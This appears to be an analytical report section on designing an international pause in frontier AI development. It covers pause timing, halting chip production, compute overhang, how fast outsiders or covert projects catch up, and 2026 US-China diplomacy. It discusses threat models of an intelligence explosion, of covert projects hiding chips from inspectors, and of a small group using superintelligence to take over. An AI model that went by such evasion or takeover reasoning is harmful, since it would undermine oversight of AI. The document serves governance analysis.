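- **Concentrated power.** This is his main concern. Countries might merge their AI projects into one, or a single country might use military superiority to make the others stop.
- **Advantage for authoritarian states.** Democracies that are ahead could lose their lead, through rules that bind only them or through agreements that give rivals time and technical secrets.
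- **Exposure to other dangers.** The world would face threats such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war for longer without help from safe superintelligence.
- **Backlash and overhang.** Poorly designed limits could anger people without making AI safer, or build up a harmful overhang.
- **Wasted effort.** Campaigners might spend years on an agreement that never happens.

Most of these costs grow with the length of the pause, which is a reason not to start long before the danger. Biological risk is an exception. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, the world becomes more dangerous during a late pause, because people can already use the more capable models. Carlsmith mentions this as a reason to pause earlier.

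The best time to start a pause depends on what people plan to do with the extra years. Carlsmith mainly wants AI systems to do safety research, since human researchers are too few and too slow, and stronger models are useful for that. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to make humans intelligent enough to solve the problem, so they have little reason to wait for better AI. But Carlsmith expects methods of enhancing biological brains to take more than a decade, which is longer than he thinks a pause could last.

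### Early and late pauses with and without a limit on chips

The overhang from pausing early depends heavily on whether chip production stops too. The comparison below assumes, as in the earlier example, that chips double and algorithms improve 3-fold every year. It starts with today's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents and ignores chip wear. Every pause ends five years from now, algorithmic research continues throughout, and today's capability equals 1.

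| What stops, and when | Chips after five years | Permitted capability during the pause | Possible capability after five years | Overhang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, now | 1.6 billion | 1 | 7,776 | 7,776 |
| Training, in three years | 1.6 billion | 216 | 7,776 | 36 |
| Training and chip production, now | 50 million | 1 | 243 | 243 |
| Training and chip production, in three years | 400 million | 216 | 1,944 | 9 |
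| Chip production now, training in three years | 50 million | 27 | 243 | 9 |

If chip production continues during a pause, the starting date doesn't change what developers could build after five years. It only affects how much of that progress they have already made when the pause ends. An early start leaves nearly all of it for the end, so each added year of pause makes the gap between what developers have built and what they could build six times as large. In that case, supporters of waiting are right that a later pause creates less overhang.

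If chip production stops along with training, starting the pause early freezes the chip stock at a much smaller size. Developers could reach a level of 243 after five years, compared with 1,944 if both stopped later. The jump would still be larger after the early start, because developers would have five years of unused algorithms instead of two.

The smaller stock of chips under an early freeze would also be easier to police. If inspectors missed one chip in 500, they would miss 100,000 today and 800,000 in three years. A covert project would also take longer to reach a given capability. Suppose it hides 10% of the chips on the day production stops and its algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year. After an early freeze, it would take about seven years to reach the capability that the frontier would otherwise have reached in three. After a late freeze, it would get there about five years from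 now. The early freeze adds nearly two years, entirely because there are fewer chips to hide.

Growing chip stocks also limit how long an international pause can last. In Gan's model, a country will honour an agreement only while it has enough time to respond to a rival's secret progress. As computing power grows, cheating gets faster and deterring it takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the country that is behind could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, and the agreement stops being worthwhile for at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

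So an early pause that let computing power grow might break down before the dangerous period began. But Gan holds the stakes fixed, and a secret lead would matter less if the pause had begun while AI was still harmless. Waiting is also risky in this model, because a trailing country with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which is too fast for the agreement to work at the assumed monitoring cost. If China is likely to narrow the gap in computing power, an early agreement would therefore have a better chance than a late one.

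The last row of the table combines the main advantages of both approaches. Chip production stops now, while developers keep training better models for three years with the chips they have. Safety researchers get models with 27 times today's effective compute, and the later pause leaves only a 9-fold gap. This resembles the order Davidson prefers, in which software advances before chips. But it would impose the large costs of a chip halt years before most governments saw a need for it, and the models might become dangerous before the three years end.

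### Preparing now and stopping at a trigger

Many people prefer to prepare a pause now and start it when AI reaches an agreed level. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong, because governments could slow down if the evidence of danger grew.

Lifland and colleagues are confident that governments should slow frontier AI aggressively from about the point they call Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030. Some of them think starting the slowdown today would clearly be good, while others expect the effect to be neutral or slightly positive. They all support a moderate trial now, so that officials learn how to enforce the rules.

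They disagree partly about which stage a slowdown would lengthen. Slowing down before the milestone mostly delays its arrival and adds less time to the more dangerous stage after it. Starting early may also use up some of the US lead over China. But American companies are still vulnerable to theft by foreign governments, so going at full speed could let China steal more capable models. If companies used the slower years to improve security, the United States might keep a larger lead when it mattered.

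Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose a basic domestic pause today with almost no preparation. An unprepared international pause would be much cruder, and each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a while. Developing equipment in advance that limits existing chips to inference could avoid this. They would also choose auditors beforehand and test their minimum share of compute for safety research.

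Barnett concentrates on keeping chips where governments could regulate them, using measures that would not stop anyone from training a model. He would require new chips to verify their location before they will work, and have small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips. He would also keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their main data centres are.

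IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026) argues that there is good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that the resulting acceleration and danger are much less certain. It still recommends some preparation, partly because disruption from AI could provoke hasty measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

The main weakness of this approach is that governments may recognise the trigger too late. *The scramble*, a 2026 post about preparing to slow AI, considers stopping before AI can improve itself and asks how anyone would know when that point was near. The Automated Coder milestone has the same problem, because it depends on what companies would do in a hypothetical situation. The companies would know best whether they had reached the milestone, and would have a strong reason to deny it. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge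 that by the time people agree it has been reached, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones.

Starting a pause slightly late could lose most of its benefit. In Gan's scenario, if a government planned to stop halfway to top-expert AI but acted three months late, the pause would begin only after the entire second half, which carries three quarters of the danger. According to another of his papers, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a pause can keep risk below a set limit only if it starts before risk exceeds that limit and ends before the country loses its lead. In one of the paper's examples, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months for safety research, but the country's lead allows only 12.

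Readers of Grace's post disagreed about how fast governments can move. One expected several rounds of negotiation, followed by an agreement that took effect two years later. Another cited recent US controls on Anthropic's Fable model as evidence that the US government can act quickly, and thought that just ordering the largest companies to stop would achieve about 80% of a proper pause. But restricting who may use a model is easier than stopping its developer from building the next one. A quick order to American companies also would not stop China, so the United States would rely on its lead while the two countries negotiated.

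Governments could allow for such delays by choosing a trigger well short of the danger, though they might then pause too soon. They would also have to decide whether to limit chip production in the meantime. Auditors and inspection equipment don't slow production, so if the trigger were two years away and computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, governments would have almost seven times as much of it to control by then. To keep the stock of chips small, they would have to limit production before the trigger, while the evidence of danger was still in dispute.

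## Can any design work without worldwide control of computing?

Developers not covered by a pause can keep training, and once one of them approaches the capability level at which the others stopped, the countries that paused have a strong reason to restart at full speed. How long a pause can last and how abruptly it ends therefore depend on who takes part.

### One country, two countries or nearly all

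Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, they expected the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. They concluded that a halt has to cover all countries.

The table also shows the overhang that a halt to training would leave after that time, assuming chips grow 2.6-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold each year.

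| Who stops training | Likely first to catch up | Time gained | Overhang by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States | A Chinese company | About 6 months | 2.8 |
| The United States and China | A developer in another country | About 2 years | 61 |
| Nearly all states | A covert project | More than a decade, by Plan A's estimate | Enormous, unless chips and research stop too |

A pause by the United States alone would be too short to build up much overhang. Its weakness is that the government would probably drop the rules within a day of seeing a Chinese company catch up. Broader agreements can last longer, so they have a much greater need for designs that limit overhang.

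The six-month estimate still looks about right for models. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months in August 2026. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable.

The gap in chips is much wider. Roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to IFP, and China has about a tenth. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China is "probably many years behind" on chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, while they tried to develop their own. Beijing has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national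 network of data centres, with 80% of the chips made in China, but Chinese factories may not be able to make enough chips by the projected date of 2028, according to *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026).

National totals are a poor guide to how long China would need, though. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million. OpenAI had access to 1.7 million, so if Beijing had pooled the country's chips, one Chinese project could have had more computing power than OpenAI.

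Few developers outside the United States and China have comparable computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known sites in operation. A pause by the United States and China could therefore plausibly last a couple of years, and perhaps longer if other countries can't buy more chips.

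### How soon an outsider catches up

Let s be an outsider's computing power as a share of what the leading developer had when the pause began. Let g be the yearly improvement in the algorithms the outsider can use, h the yearly growth in its chips, and p the yearly growth in the capability that the rules permit. Then

years to catch up = log(1 ÷ s) ÷ log(g × h ÷ p)

In a full pause, p is 1. An outsider with a tenth of the frontier's computing, no new chips, and algorithms that improve threefold a year needs log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years, to catch up. This assumes the outsider knows the frontier's methods at the start and that later improvements work equally well in its smaller training runs. If its methods were six months out of date, it would need six months longer.

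| What changes | Years to catch up with 10% of the computing | Years with 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The outsider's chips double every year | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Algorithms improve only 1.9-fold a year at its scale | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Research limits halve algorithmic progress | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Research limits leave a tenth of algorithmic progress | 21 | 42 |
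| Permitted capability doubles every year | 5.7 | 11.4 |

The 1.9-fold rate comes from Forethought's calculation for small training runs. If algorithms depended on scale as strongly as they do in the simple model where capability equals min(A, T) × T, the outsider would never catch up without more chips. With a tenth of the frontier's training compute, the outsider would stay at a hundredth of its capability however good the outsider's algorithms became.

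Research limits help only if they slow the methods that the outsider uses. A ban in the United States and China would cover most frontier research today, but an outsider could continue its own research. The 21-year figure assumes that the outsider makes no more progress than everyone else.

In the last row, permitted capability doubles every year, and an outsider takes almost three times as long to catch up as under a full stop because the limit keeps rising. This favours pacing, but it also means that everyone lives with stronger AI in the meantime.

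An outsider that caught up with the frozen frontier would also still have to advance from there to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long that would take. The outsider would have further to go if the pause came early, but could be only months away if it came just before the dangerous stage.

### Which countries each design needs

A halt to chip production needs the fewest participants. If the few countries that control the supply chain stopped making AI chips, most of the world couldn't get new ones, whether or not it had signed an agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, calls control over new chips easy because all the important companies and factories are in the United States, China or states that depend on them. Few governments would have to agree, but "easy" understates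 what Taiwan and South Korea would lose.

China is the only country that could keep producing AI chips on its own. If it had 10% of the world's AI chips and doubled its stock every year while everyone else's stayed fixed, it would match the rest of the world combined after 3.2 years. It would probably take longer, because Chinese companies have relied partly on legally bought and smuggled Nvidia chips, and a halt would cut off both supplies. A halt without China could therefore still work for several years, but not indefinitely.

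Monitoring existing chips works only if every large holder takes part. About 18% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. Out of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 3.6 million, enough to match the largest known training run in under two days if someone could combine them. That is unlikely because the chips are spread across many countries and American companies own a lot of them. The US government could require those companies to follow the same rules abroad.

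Barnett thinks governments could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, as long as those states had few chips. He warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

A training cap covers only the developers whose computing is monitored, and it is more vulnerable to outsiders if it falls over time. Under a fixed cap at the size of today's largest run, compliant developers benefit from better algorithms as much as outsiders do, so an outsider with a constant tenth of their computing never catches up. If regulators instead lower the cap to hold capability steady as algorithms improve, the same outsider catches up in 2.1 years. A falling cap therefore needs broader participation than a fixed one, or a freeze on new chips so that outsiders at least can't add to their stock.

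Limits on research are the least effective when only some countries adopt them, because a method discovered in one country can spread to any other and, as Barnett points out, researchers could move to countries that refuse to monitor them. Few people can advance the frontier, so governments could watch for such moves, but a research ban in one country would still mostly send the work abroad.

Domestic rules can also send data centres abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank countries by the returns a new data centre would earn, and find that construction speed matters most. The United States and the United Arab Emirates lead the ranking, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. An American freeze on new data centres would therefore move some construction to those countries unless it also covered American companies' foreign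 sites and the export of their chips. A cap on the share of compute a company uses for research has less of this problem, because it can apply to the company's chips wherever they are.

### Would slowing American companies also slow China?

The standard objection to domestic pacing is that it gives away the American lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that pacing would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms and models to steal.

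The strength of this reply depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. If the lead is six months and copying supplies half of China's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, then without copying China would need a year to close the gap instead of six months, which matches Lifland and colleagues' estimate. If copying supplied only a quarter, China would need eight months.

American models would still exist during a pause, however, and Chinese companies could keep learning from any that customers can use. Copying might get them most of the way to the level of those models and stop helping only when they tried to go beyond it. American companies could prevent some of this by keeping their best models private and improving security, which is easier when they aren't racing to release the next one. So the reply is sound, but it supports only about a year of domestic pacing, not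 a halt of several years. Lifland and colleagues recommend moving to international rules as early as possible.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy draw the opposite conclusion from the rivalry. They want democracies to build faster, because the countries that host the data centres will shape how people use AI. They add that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so catastrophic accidents would be more likely if those governments led the AI race. This is a serious reason not to give up the lead, but it doesn't make racing safe for a democracy. Someone who thinks developers can't yet control superintelligence has little reason to prefer that it be built in America.

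Chip controls could make domestic pacing last longer. In the table above, an outsider whose chips double every year catches up in 1.3 years instead of 2.1. In his September essay, Amodei accordingly paired his call for a slowdown with a request that Washington stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

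These two aims conflict. Amodei also wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", and tighter controls make it easier for Beijing to see any slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A government that expects an agreement soon might offer to relax some controls in exchange for inspections, while one that expects no agreement has more reason to tighten them.

### Covert projects

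If nearly all states took part, the remaining outsider would be a project hidden by one of them. Plan A's analysis, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% and put them all into a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

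The 1.5% figure is plausible but may be too low. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 1.5% would be 300,000. That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million for chips smuggled into China by then. Documented cases alone account for nearly 300,000. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and Beijing could declare them if it joined an agreement. But they have no reliable sales records, so they would be the obvious chips to hide first if it wanted to cheat.

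The decade is less certain. Lawful companies in the Plan A scenario use about half their chips for research, while a covert project could use all of its own, so its 1.5% of the stock equals about 3% of the chips lawful companies use for research. Under Davidson's value, a tenfold cut in computing makes research five times slower, so the project would need about 12 years to make a year of ordinary progress. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would need about six. Both figures assume that the project starts a year from superintelligence and gets no outside help. Stolen models or leaked algorithms would shorten the time.

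The formula for catching up gives a shorter time. A project with 1.5% of the frontier's computing and algorithms that improve 3-fold a year would match the frozen frontier in 3.8 years. The formula assumes the project gets every new algorithm without having to develop it, while the longer estimates assume it does its own research with few chips. The actual time would be closer to 3.8 years if an agreement left researchers free to publish, and closer to the longer estimates if it restricted research well.

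Hidden chips also matter more when declared chips are scarce. Suppose a country hides 100,000 H100-equivalents and the others find out and restart their own research. With 20 million declared chips, they would have 200 times as much computing power and, at Davidson's value, could do research about 41 times as fast as the covert project. If governments had destroyed all but 740,000 declared chips to offset three years of better algorithms, they could do research only about four times as fast.

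A large declared stock of computing hardware is therefore both a source of overhang and a reserve against cheating. The reserve helps only if governments notice the cheating project in time and can restart AI development without causing the disaster they were trying to prevent.

Every version of worldwide control gets harder to maintain over time. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's hardware can train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make an agreement, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a two-year run on the draft treaty's 16 unmonitored chips could match the largest known training run after about 5.7 years, or about 11 if research limits halved that progress.

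### What governments did in 2026

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, and other industry leaders, including Altman and Musk, publicly agreed. President Trump rejected it the next day. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he acknowledged a need for some regulation but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins".

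Congress was divided. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but feared losing the country's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action to slow AI down. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told AI companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Such a promise would cover even less of the world's computing than an American law, and each company would still worry about the ones that hadn't joined. Garekar (2026) judges in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that major safety laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a serious incident.

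China criticised the essay but did not reject cooperation. According to Castillo and Chan, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

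Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Xi used a BRICS summit to propose a China-led network of open-source AI for developing countries. Such a network would be hard to combine with strict limits on sharing models and methods. A country that can download a strong model starts much closer to the frontier, and nobody can take the model back. Hsiao adds that Amodei concedes a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

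Later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Beijing called the talks an important way to advance AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The two governments also planned to share testing methods (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

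The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead.

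None of these agreements limits training, research or chips. An incident channel could still help prepare for a pause, since the countries involved would need a quick way to ask about a suspicious data centre. Shared testing methods might later help them agree on when to lift a limit. Both governments are cooperating on how to handle powerful AI, but they care most about the competition to build it, which a joint pause would require them to stop.

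Plan A argues that China might agree anyway because it is behind and would do better with an enforced tie than by losing the race, and because it shares some American worries about disruption and loss of control. The United States would have to be willing to give up its lead, which is the opposite of Trump's stated policy.

### Would worldwide control concentrate power?

Rules strong enough to control the world's computing could also help a government control its people. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that if concentrated political power is a worse problem than advanced AI, concentrating it further is the wrong way to solve the AI problem. The draft treaty would let the United States and China make most decisions. Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but they would have little real voting power. Leaders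 who gained the power to inspect every large computer might not want to give it up.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. Plan A argues that a race could be worse because, even if a company learned to control its AIs, a tiny group, possibly one person, might command the world's only superintelligences for several months and could use them to take over. The plan tries to avoid this by letting dozens of companies catch up, rather than creating a single global AI project. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would check that it did.

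This reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but less so to someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology, who would be accepting new state powers to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen. It also addresses the fear of a world government better than the fear of domestic surveillance, because two rival governments can monitor each other's data centres while spying on their own citizens.

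How much surveillance an agreement needs depends on its design and how long it has been in force. A production halt mainly requires watching factories, while research limits involve tracking people and reading their work. As algorithms improve, monitoring also has to cover ever smaller clusters. Astral Codex Ten expects that stopping this trend entirely could take measures that seem authoritarian or a general slowdown in economic progress. It therefore recommends using the time that an agreement provides, and doing so within a decade or two.
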